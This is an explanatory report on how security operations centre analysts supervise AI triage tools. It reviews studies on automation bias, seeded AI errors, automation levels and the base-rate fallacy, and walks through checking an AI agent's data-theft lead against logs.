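# Training security analysts to supervise AI tools: skills, simulation exercises and evidence

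## What does a security analyst supervise when AI takes the first look?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks, investigates signs of attack and starts the response. Its analysts work daily with alerts, which are notices from monitoring software that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but someone still has to check them. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of this work by sorting alerts, gathering evidence, drafting reports and, in some designs, acting on its own conclusions. Human analysts increasingly check the software's work, which is a different job from investigating alerts themselves.

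### Inside a security operations centre

*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, describes SOC models ranging from no standing team at a small business, to a single central SOC for a university or mid-sized firm, to an outside provider that monitors many clients for a fee.

Most sizeable SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts, who are usually junior, triage alerts, closing those they judge harmless and passing on the rest. Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 passes on. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Some schemes add a fourth tier for policy and legal duties. The least experienced analysts therefore often take the first look. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen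 and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial SOC with seven permanent employees and two to nine student interns each semester. The interns classified live alerts after two weeks of training.

The central tool is the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. It works alongside network sensors, software on laptops and servers that records what programs do, and often a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs fixed sequences of steps called playbooks.

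One alert shows how the parts connect. A laptop on a university network contacts a web address whose name fits a pattern typical of "tunnels", connections that let outsiders reach a machine through the network's defences. A sensor matches the traffic to a pattern on its list of suspicious ones and sends a record to the SIEM, which produces an alert. A Tier 1 analyst opens the ticket, checks the outside address against reputation services, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. The SIEM returns only a temporary network address, so the analyst looks up which device held that address at the time, and then who owns the device. Each search depends on the result of the previous one. The analyst then writes a report, attaches screenshots as evidence, and closes or escalates the ticket.

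That sequence comes from a university SOC where two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts during a study of about fourteen months. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and a small fraction of the time making judgements. This is why triage attracts automation.

The judgement is still the hard part, because the rule has often fired correctly even when the activity is harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then studied 21 in depth. The practitioners attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched the activity but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. The tunnel alert is an example, because setting up a tunnel is not unusual on a campus where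 students run their own machines, and no reputation service records this.

### Detectors, assistants and agents

AI enters the alert's path at three places, and the analyst can see and change different things at each.

A statistical detector is a model trained on past data to recognise attacks or normal behaviour. It raises an alert when new activity resembles an attack or departs from normal behaviour. The analyst sees the alert, usually with a severity score and sometimes with the features that raised the score. The analyst can dismiss the alert, and the SOC can change the score threshold for raising alerts. The analyst doesn't see activity that scored below the threshold.

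Screening filters work on alerts that already exist. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, which turns raw records into alerts, from screening, which determines which alerts deserve a person's attention. The simplest screening filter uses an alert's features to either pass or suppress it. A suppressed alert never joins the queue, and if the SOC stores it, an analyst can find it only by searching for it.

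An analyst can ask a language-model assistant to explain an obscure command or summarise an incident. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical records and polishing their writing, and made the decisions themselves. An analyst can correct the assistant's text, ask again or discard it, and nothing happens on the network unless the analyst acts. The risk is that the text leaves something out. Banstola and colleagues also cite a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that summaries written without human involvement often lacked critical details or contained factual errors. An analyst who reads only the summary cannot notice a missing detail, because the evidence for it is in the logs.

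AI agents go further and carry out several steps themselves. An agent chooses its next search based on the result of the last one, whereas a SOAR playbook follows the same branches every time. Banstola and colleagues built an agent called the Companion, which alternates between generating a line of reasoning and calling a tool until it has enough information to draft a report. The report ends with a recommended action and an AI verdict, which is the software's stated conclusion on the case. The Companion's tools are all read-only, so it can search logs and look up addresses but cannot close a ticket, disable an account or block traffic.

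The Companion's interface shows every reasoning step, every tool call and the raw response to each call, and its report includes screenshots of the pages it consulted. Users can add context, request further searches, rewrite the standing instructions for its investigations, or start again. But over three months, six analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion and sent a message after the opening request on only 17. Mostly they let it finish and then decided what to keep.

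Analysts reused some or all of the drafted text on 98 of the 108 tickets but kept the verdict on only 72, and on 34 they deleted the recommended action. Of 40 drafts with the verdict "uncertain", analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those 26 were tunnel alerts of the kind described above. On seven tickets the draft verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of the seven a clear software error and the other six a matter of opinion. These figures measure agreement and are weak evidence of accuracy, since the analysts had read the draft before they decided and nobody re-investigated the tickets independently. The analysts were also volunteers whom managers had picked for their experience, and they chose which tickets to bring. Controlled tests are needed to measure how accurately analysts judge AI verdicts.

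In the same records, the draft for a tunnel alert listed a web address as a suspicious indicator. The model had made the address up. It was in the right format but appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Two other errors, both malformed tool calls, had failed visibly, but this one would have been easy to miss because it looked exactly like a genuine finding. The analyst caught it by asking where the address had come from.

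The Companion leaves every ticket for a person to close. In other designs, an agent with the necessary permissions can close cases as harmless, delete phishing emails or cut an infected laptop off from the network. The analyst then sees a finished case, with whatever record the agent kept, and can reopen it or reverse the action where possible. An analyst can reconnect a laptop within minutes, but cannot recover wiped data without a copy. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's freedom varies with the stakes, and a high-stakes network change that nobody can undo always waits for a human operator.

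### From approving every step to reviewing afterwards

Several researchers have tried to create a scale for how analysts and AI divide security work. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed recent version, with five levels adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the software does | When a person decides | Example |
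|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Collects records only | At every step | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1, assisted | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Before every action | A model ranks alerts; an analyst resets the password |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Runs routine steps and proposes responses | Before critical actions | Isolation of an important server waits for confirmation |
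| 3, conditionally autonomous | Completes defined tasks alone | In exceptional cases and at periodic reviews | Software removes phishing emails and isolates infected machines |
| 4, fully autonomous | Handles whole incidents, including recovery | Afterwards, through audits | Software contains ransomware and writes the incident report |

Up to Level 2, the analyst judges individual cases before anything serious happens, but from Level 3 most cases finish without anyone looking, and the analyst reviews a selection of them or waits for a prompt from the software. Even at Level 2, human control may be weaker than it sounds. Mohsin and colleagues envision analysts quickly approving or rejecting concise notifications, which means an analyst could approve an action after reading two lines about a server, without examining the case.

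The terms used for these levels are inconsistent. "Human in the loop" usually means the software waits for a person, "on the loop" means a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" means a person at most audits later. Mohsin and colleagues head Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe its analyst as supervising from on the loop. Elsewhere they also place Level 2, where critical actions wait for approval, on the loop. Asking which actions wait for a person is a better way to compare products than relying on the label.

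The framework also offers a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analyst's trust in the software. These and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ all range from 0 to 1. Trust rises with how well the software explains itself and how well it has performed, and falls with uncertainty. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a task scores 0.8 for both complexity and risk. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.6, which is Level 2. With trust at 0.9, it is 0.92, which is Level 4. High trust cancels almost all the effect of risk, and at T = 1 the formula gives full autonomy for any task. That is a doubtful rule for a hospital's servers, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions, whatever the level of trust, avoids it. The formula is best read as a list of factors to consider. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate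 the framework with an assistant in a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, but they describe no comparison group, so the exercise cannot show that the levels are right.

A tool's autonomy is separate from its type. The Companion is an agent, since it plans and runs its own searches, but it is at Level 1 because it has no power to act. A simple statistical filter that suppresses alerts without review makes the final decision on those alerts.

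### Relying on the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence. For example, an analyst might approve isolating a laptop because the AI tool labels it "malicious, high confidence", without opening the log entries. This does harm when the output is wrong, whether the tool has flagged harmless activity or missed an attack.

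An error of commission is acting on a wrong AI verdict. The clear mistake in the university SOC could have led to one. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's internet address. The alert's background material linked to a known piece of data-stealing malware that uses services of this kind, and the Companion's draft named that malware as though it were on the computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. Believing the draft and cutting the computer off would have been an error of commission, as would closing a real intrusion because the AI verdict was "benign".

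An error of omission is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. Suppose an intruder logs in at night with a stolen password, and the login scores just below the detector's threshold. The analyst could work through the whole queue, judge every alert correctly and still end the shift unaware of the intruder.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst relies appropriately by confirming a correct phishing verdict and deleting the email, and by rejecting the incorrect malware verdict on the Windows computer. Rejecting every verdict is as much a failure as accepting every one. Mohsin and colleagues make the same point about trust, since too much lets errors through and too little makes people redo sound work. Assessments need to measure how analysts respond to both correct and incorrect verdicts, because an analyst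 who approves everything will look excellent as long as the AI is right.

### Ten real attacks in ten thousand alerts

How often an AI detector's flags are correct depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If 10 of 10,000 alerts come from real attacks, a detector that flags 90% of the real ones and 2% of the harmless ones will flag 9 real alerts and about 200 harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags will be correct.

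| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of the 209 leads the AI flags for the analyst, 9 are real, or about 4%. People who hear that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts tend to expect a much higher share. This is the base-rate fallacy, which means neglecting how common something is. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with the formal account of it for intrusion detection. Catching all 10 attacks would raise the share of real leads only to about 5%. To make half the leads real, the SOC would have to cut wrong flags from 2% of harmless alerts to about 0.09%.

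Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, a tenth of the rate in the example. At that rate, the same detector would produce roughly 200 leads, and on average fewer than one would be real.

The detector is still useful because it saves time. One analyst at the university SOC estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. At that pace, 10,000 alerts would take 2,500 hours and the 209 leads about 52. But the analysts who use it have two supervisory duties. The first is to check the leads. Most are false, so it is tempting to dismiss them all, including the nine real attacks. The second concerns the 9,791 alerts that nobody was going to read, which include the tenth attack.

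Analysts need to sample that pile, but a small random sample will probably miss a rare attack. If they drew 200 of the unflagged alerts at random, their chance of picking the one real attack would be about 2%. If they drew 300 and found nothing, they could say with 95% confidence only that real attacks make up less than about 1% of the pile, or about 98 of its 9,791 alerts. A small random sample is better at catching common faults. If a badly written suppression rule had wrongly hidden one alert in twenty, 60 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. To find rare misses, analysts have to choose where to look, for instance among alerts from the most important servers or cases that an agent closed on little evidence.

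A SOC can also test its detector with attacks it already knows about. Kersten and colleagues replayed recorded attack traffic into the SOC's sensors because real attacks were too rare to wait for, and they altered the times and target addresses to look plausible. Ten attacks produced 22 alerts, mixed in with the genuine ones. The study used them to observe how analysts investigate, but a SOC could use the same method to count how many of the replayed attacks its detector turned into leads.

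## How well do analysts judge an AI's verdicts?

A SOC can replay known attacks to find out what its detector misses. Researchers can test analysts in much the same way, by giving them cases with known answers along with AI verdicts, some of which are wrong. A mistake that an experimenter deliberately puts in the AI's output is called a seeded error.

Such a test measures the share of correct verdicts the analyst accepts and the share of wrong verdicts the analyst rejects. An analyst who relies on the AI appropriately scores high on both. A SOC manager will also want to know whether the analyst and AI together do better than the analyst alone, and better than the AI alone, since the SOC could let the AI decide. Only one of the experiments below reports both comparisons.

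### A phishing queue with seeded errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative trial so far, which tested a Microsoft agent that triages emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company. About a quarter had less than a year's experience and about a third had more than three years. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not and could not go back. For every email, they could open a screenshot, the raw text, a list of its links and pictures of the pages those links led to. Good-faith participants earned between $35 and $85 depending on speed and accuracy, and correctly judging a malicious email counted four times as much as correctly judging a harmless one.

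Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short rationale for each email, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The 59 in the "Blind" group got the same ordering but heard nothing about AI, so that the effect of the sorted queue could be separated from that of the verdicts.

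The emails came from a random sample of 93 reports by Microsoft employees, 11 of which expert graders judged malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono simulated a weaker agent to give the analysts mistakes to catch. He made ten false negatives by changing the verdict on malicious emails to "not malicious" and attaching a rationale the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the rationale for a real one. He also made five false positives, which were harmless emails with a "malicious" verdict.

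Every queue of 25 emails included one malicious email that the simulated agent judged harmless and one harmless email that it judged malicious. Its other 23 verdicts, on four malicious and 19 harmless emails, were correct. The agent therefore found four of the five malicious emails (80% recall), and four of its five "malicious" verdicts were right (80% precision). According to Bono, these figures are close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

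| The agent's verdict | Aware analysts who judged the email correctly | Control analysts who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% |

The Aware analysts accepted most of the correct verdicts but rejected only about half of the wrong ones. Analysts who had not seen the agent's verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails it had supposedly cleared, while those who had seen it caught 54% (bottom row). If the agent had no effect, a gap that wide would occur by chance about once in a thousand trials. Each analyst saw only one such email, so roughly 26 of the 56 who saw the verdict missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 who did not.

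Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, because the Aware group fell for the seeded false positives about as often as the control group did. But each person saw only one such email, so a trial of this size would probably miss a moderate effect. Bono also cites the 53% longer that Aware analysts spent on malicious emails, but the published times are inconsistent: 2.8 and 1.9 seconds per malicious email, beside averages of 50.5 and 56.9 seconds for the whole queue.

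Over the whole queue, the Aware group was only slightly faster than the control group, and the difference could be due to chance. The trial's headline gain, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per analyst minute, assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and people read only the rest. The product works this way in practice, but nobody in the trial did, so Bono calculated the gain by combining the Aware analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the others. The gain falls to 3.1 times when 20% of emails are malicious and the agent has the simulated error rate. Using the Blind group for comparison, he attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and rationales.

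### Reading only what the agent flags

Reviewing only the emails that an AI agent flags can miss more attacks than reading every email. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent flags 80 of those 100. If a reviewer correctly confirms 95% of the 80, the pair finds 76 malicious emails, because the agent missed 20 and the reviewer wrongly dismissed four. A person who read all 1,000 emails and recognised 85% of the malicious ones would find 85.

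If the agent also flags 20 harmless emails, the reviewer reads 100, which takes about 1 hour 20 minutes at 50 seconds each. Reading all 1,000 takes almost 14 hours, so finding the extra nine malicious emails takes well over an hour more work for each one. A SOC might accept that for messages to its payroll department but not for other messages.

Under this rule the reviewer can only remove flags, so the pair can never find more than the agent found. Removing a flag helps when the flag is wrong and does harm when it is right. In the trial, 80% times 88% gives the pair a recall of 70%, against 79% for the control group. Bono reports no statistically significant difference, since the gap narrows to four points after an adjustment for experience and chance could easily produce it. But one of his stated questions was whether recall stays within about three points of manual work, and an estimate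 of minus four from a small trial doesn't show that it does. When the agent was as accurate as it was on the original 93 emails, the pair's recall was 88%, higher than the control group's.

The rates in the table above also allow a comparison Bono does not make, with the simulated agent working alone. Applied to a queue of 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails, they give these averages:

| Arrangement | Malicious emails found, of 5 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 20 | Correct judgements, of 25 |
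|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| Analyst alone | 4.1 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Analyst reads everything and sees the verdicts | 4.1 | 3.2 | 20.9 |
| Analyst reads only the flagged emails | 3.5 | 0.5 | 23.0 |

Seeing the verdicts helped the analysts mainly by cutting their false alarms by more than half, but they still made more mistakes than the agent alone. Reviewing only the flagged emails led to the same total number of errors as the agent alone. On average, it removed half a false alarm per queue but missed half a malicious email more. The analyst-alone row implies a recall of 82%, slightly above the 79% in the published averages.

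Bono argues that analysts gain little from reading the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. By the figures in the table, reading them catches about half a malicious email more per queue, but adds 20 emails to read and nearly three false alarms. Analysts who read the cleared emails without seeing the verdicts would probably catch more, as the control group did, but that group also wrongly flagged 35% of the correctly cleared emails, against 14% for the Aware group. The trial did not test having analysts read only the cleared emails without the verdicts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists a similar method, having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, among those known to reduce over-reliance.

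The seeded errors were probably easier to catch than real ones. Bono made them from emails the agent had judged correctly, whereas an agent's real misses are likely to be the most convincing fakes, which may fool people too. The borrowed rationales were also generic, and rationales that cited details of the email itself might have persuaded more analysts. If so, the 54% and the 83% both overstate how many of an agent's errors a person would catch in practice.

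### Help that comes without a verdict

ContextBuddy, a research tool from the Australian science agency CSIRO, leaves the verdict to the analyst. It selects the kinds of information most relevant to an alert, such as packet counts or connection timing, and shows how strongly each item counts for or against each type of attack. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion-detection system. After a half-hour introduction, each participant classified four alerts with all the available information and four with only the information the tool had selected.

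With the tool, accuracy rose from 65.4% (34 of 52 answers) to 86.5% (45 of 52), and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds, or 24%. Singh and colleagues report the accuracy gain as 21.1%, but it is 21.1 percentage points. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one kind of alert, harmless traffic that automatic classification had mistaken for an attack. No participant got that kind right without the tool, but 7 of 13 did with it.

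ContextBuddy alone classified 9 of the 12 test alerts correctly (75%), so participants using it did better than either the software or participants working alone. This is the only experiment in this section to show that, and it involved just 13 beginners and 12 alerts. The advantage also disappeared in a third round, when participants could switch between the selected information and all of it. Accuracy returned to 65.4% and the average time to 183 seconds. That round always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Participants said afterwards that the two views suggested different conclusions on the harder alerts, and that some of them followed the tool while others trusted their own reading.

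Because participants had no verdict to accept or reject, the study can't measure reliance in the sense used above. It does suggest that software can help a beginner by narrowing the evidence without naming an answer.

### How the advice looks and who it comes from

Commercial assistants usually name an answer and give reasons for it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2025), Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four ways of presenting those reasons. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Two senior analysts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

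| Style | What the participant saw | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload rating, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A bar showing how sure the AI was | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | Two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with written reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

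A counterfactual might be that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The hybrid and counterfactual styles did significantly better than the others. But the study had no group without AI, and Rajhans gives no figure for how often the AI was right, so an 82% score could be better or worse than the AI's own. If the AI was usually right, a more persuasive style would raise scores simply by getting people to agree with the AI.

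The study's measure of "trust calibration" has a similar problem, because it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, and a high score doesn't show that the trust was deserved. More tellingly, novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. This fits the wider research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, in which explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task oneself. Counterfactuals may have helped because they give the analyst something specific to check, though participants also found them the most tiring.

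People may also react to the word "AI" itself. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) asked 57 master's students in computer science to judge how likely attackers were to exploit eight software flaws. The students had about three hours of lectures the day before. They read shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each ending in a recommendation of "medium" or "high". The recommendation was labelled as coming from either "A. Milliband", a human analyst with over 15 years' experience, or "HackHunter", an established algorithm with high accuracy scores, but no AI produced any of the advice. For half of the reports, the researchers reversed the Centre's rating to create wrong advice.

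The odds of a student disagreeing with the advice were about 1.9 times as high when it carried the AI label. They were about 1.4 times as high when the advice was wrong, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.071). The students reacted more clearly to the label than to whether the advice was right. Those with some security experience disagreed less overall, and van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that they were better at spotting wrong recommendations. When asked directly, students rated the human and AI recommendations as equally biased.

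The label effect calls for caution because, in the published schedule for one of the two student groups, all advice credited to the human works out as "medium" and all advice credited to the AI as "high". In that group, distrust of AI can't be distinguished from reluctance to call a flaw high-risk. The other group may have had the opposite pairing, which the key to the schedule also defines. Either way, the students saw a made-up name and had no track record to go on, whereas the phishing analysts had been told how accurate their agent was and relied on it when it cleared an email.

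### Faster, but how accurate?

Several other studies involve working analysts, though they measure time better than judgement. Yusifbayli (2025), in *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, had nine analysts investigate simulated incidents by hand and then with Microsoft Security Copilot, a language-model assistant. The 42 manual investigations took 1,140 minutes and the 42 assisted ones took 469, or about 27 minutes each against 11. (The thesis's own account of how many incidents each analyst completed adds up to 38.)

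Analysts worked on the same or similar incidents in both rounds, so some of the saving may come from having seen them before. The thesis was meant to compare the analysts' classifications with known answers, but its accuracy results are only the analysts' opinions. They gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 when asked whether Copilot made their classifications more accurate, and they felt more confident about 12 of the incidents. People can be confident and wrong, so neither figure shows that the analysts caught any mistake by Copilot.

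*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a larger comparison by the Cloud Security Alliance, found that analysts using an AI investigation product from Dropzone AI worked 45–61% faster than those without it and scored 22–29% higher on accuracy. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the researchers randomly assigned the 148 participants and scored them against model answers written by experts. According to Dropzone AI, the comparison group worked by hand with security tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Dropzone AI supported the project but, the Alliance states, had no influence on the findings.

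Random assignment and the number of participants make this study better evidence of speed than the thesis. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because it covered escalated alerts where a person has to validate a malicious finding, according to a passage of the report quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). An analyst who agrees with a correct AI does well in such cases, but they don't test whether the same analyst would reject a wrong verdict.

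Banstola and colleagues estimate that their Companion saved its heaviest users in the live university SOC 30–50% of the time per ticket, compared with the analysts' own estimates of manual working time. They regard a controlled experiment there as unfeasible because it would have disrupted the work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compares ways of displaying an AI's confidence, but its "analysts" are fixed decision rules applied to a dataset, so its results are not evidence about people.

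### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Some researchers and vendors argue that human review will soon do more harm than good, at least on routine cases. Software already scores well. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives ranges of 85–90% and 70–80% for Tier 2 analysts, but these are typical figures from operations, and it did not test analysts on the same cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly on one of the two datasets. Only five of those alerts were real attacks, so calling every alert harmless would have scored 30 out of 35, and GPT-5's one error was a missed attack.

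The accuracy of an AI tool's verdicts depends on its design as well as its model. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a new method that dismissed about four-fifths of 1,247 alerts, and 99.3% of the dismissed alerts were harmless. An existing method using the same model scored only 0.371 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method would still have left about seven attacks among roughly 1,000 dismissed alerts. Rereading all of those alerts would take over 250 hours at 15 minutes per ticket, a university analyst's estimate.

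Modelled results support the same side. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless events. If an analyst who recognises 90% of attacks then checks every alert, detection drops to 88.5% and the false-alarm rate to 0.7%. Among 10,000 events with 10 real attacks, the analyst's review would miss about one more attack and remove over 1,300 false alarms. These inputs are assumed, but the phishing trial showed the same pattern with real people. On the original emails, the agent found all the phishing, and analysts who reviewed its flags would have dismissed 12% of it.

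A short formula gives the break-even point. Let p be the share of the AI's verdicts that are correct, a the share of correct verdicts the analyst accepts, and r the share of wrong verdicts the analyst rejects. When there are only two possible answers, the pair's accuracy is

p·a + (1 − p)·r

Human review improves on the AI alone only if analysts reject more wrong verdicts than correct ones. The Aware analysts accepted about 86% of the correct verdicts and rejected 50% of the wrong ones. At those rates, review would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. The simulated agent was right 92% of the time. To match it while catching only half its mistakes, the analysts would have had to accept about 96% of its correct verdicts. This calculation assumes that people behave the same whatever the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful, since they may look less carefully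 when they meet fewer mistakes.

One good argument for human review is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though some do much more harm than others. Deleting a newsletter does almost no harm, so an AI agent may as well delete the phishing emails it finds without asking. Disconnecting a hospital server by mistake could be worse than responding ten minutes late to a real attack. Where false alarms do serious harm, a reviewer who removes nearly all of them is worth having even if some real attacks are missed. The model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* supports this conclusion as clearly as the opposite one. Where missed attacks are the greater danger, checking the AI's flags can't help, and people would do more good by reading a sample of what it dismissed.

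People also know things the software doesn't, such as which odd-looking activity is normal in their own organisation. The experiments above mostly removed that advantage. The phishing analysts were outsiders reading another company's mail from a folder, and the ContextBuddy participants were beginners working on public datasets. Human review might therefore add more in a real SOC than it did in these tests.

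Local knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), four analysts sorted alerts from their own SOC without knowing that software had selected some of the queues. On one unranked queue, one analyst escalated 62.2% of the alerts, another 24.2% and a third 17.2%, and their agreement was close to chance. Speed may explain some of this, since the reported number of decisions and session lengths imply under two seconds per alert. But when reviewers disagree this much, the value of a human check depends heavily on who is on shift and how long they have to look.

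## How does an analyst check a lead that an AI has raised?

How much a human check adds also depends on what the analyst does between opening a lead and closing it. An invented case shows the steps. An engineering firm keeps its drawings and contracts on a file server called FS-02. Its SOC uses an AI agent that can search logs and draft reports but cannot act on the network. At 09:20 one morning, a Tier 1 analyst opens this report:

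> Verdict: malicious, high confidence. This is likely data theft. FS-02 sent about 40 GB to an external address on each of the last seven nights, starting at about 01:00. It encrypted the traffic to hide the contents. The destination is new to this network. The account svc-backup started the transfers and appears to be compromised. Recommended action: isolate FS-02 and disable svc-backup.

Both recommended actions would do damage if the verdict is wrong. Isolating the server would cut the staff off from their drawings, and disabling the account would stop whatever else depends on it. The next transfer is due at about 01:00, so the analyst has time to check first, but not all day, because a real intruder could do other things in the meantime.

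### Separating evidence from inference

The report presents six claims as a single finding. Some are measurements that the analyst can confirm in a log, and others are the software's interpretation of those measurements. The analyst lists all six and looks for a record that could prove each one wrong.

| Claim | Where to check | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| FS-02 sent about 40 GB out on each of seven nights | Firewall log | Correct: 38 to 42 GB, from 01:00 to about 02:45 |
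| It encrypted the traffic to hide the contents | Firewall log | Encrypted, like most internet traffic; no log records a motive |
| The destination is new | Firewall log, over a longer period | Wrong: the first transfer was 36 nights ago |
| svc-backup started the transfers | FS-02's log of running programs | Correct |
| svc-backup is compromised | Sign-in log | The report cites no evidence for this |
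| This is data theft | No single log | Depends on who owns the destination and who authorised the transfers |

Sorting the claims can expose a contradiction within the report. Banstola and colleagues describe a case in which the Companion wrongly reported malware on a Windows computer, although the same draft included the result of a search that had found no matching program activity on that machine.

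### Opening the records and looking for gaps

The analyst reruns the agent's search in the SIEM and gets the same seven nights of transfers. Extending the search to 90 days shows that the transfers began 36 nights ago. The agent had searched only one week, and any regular activity looks new in a search that short.

The firewall log records addresses, times and volumes, but it can't show what data left because the traffic was encrypted. To find that out, the analyst needs FS-02's log of which files each account opened. The agent's report doesn't mention that log, where svc-backup signed in from, or whether anyone had approved a change to the server. One way to find such gaps is to ask which records would exist if the claim were true, and then check whether the report used them.

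Omissions in an AI's summary deserve as much attention as false statements. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied 18 analysts working on 50 real incidents and found both problems in summaries that the model wrote alone. Summaries that analysts worked on with the model were more readable and consistent, and took less effort. The experiments covered incident write-ups, so they don't measure how often an analyst triaging a live alert would notice an omission. Omissions are probably harder to notice during triage, because the analyst first learns of the case from the summary.

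*A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of AI in preparing and sharing threat intelligence, tested how well three language models found indicators, the technical traces of an attack. The models reported far fewer false indicators than rule-based software did, but they found only a quarter to a third of the indicators in the test data. The review recommends breaking the task into parts and tying each claim to its evidence. This would make an analyst's checks quicker, but it would not reveal the indicators the model missed.

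### Testing the innocent explanation

The analyst finds a ticket from 36 days ago in the firm's change records. The IT department had approved a nightly backup of FS-02 to cloud storage, starting at 01:00 and using svc-backup. The time, server and account all match the lead.

The ticket shows only that a backup exists, which is not enough to close the lead. If the transfers are that backup, the backup program's log should list a job each night with matching times and volumes. The storage at the other end should belong to the firm. The account should sign in only from the backup server and read only the folders on the backup list. A thief disguising the transfers as a backup would find it hard to meet all of these conditions.

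Looking up the destination address is of limited help. It belongs to a large cloud provider and has a clean reputation, but many customers share such addresses, including criminals with a rented account. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues examined seven tickets that the Companion judged malicious and the analyst judged benign. On five of them, the disagreement was about how much weight to give a clean reputation against a malicious traffic pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic, which gave the analysts a better reason to close the tickets than the reputation did.

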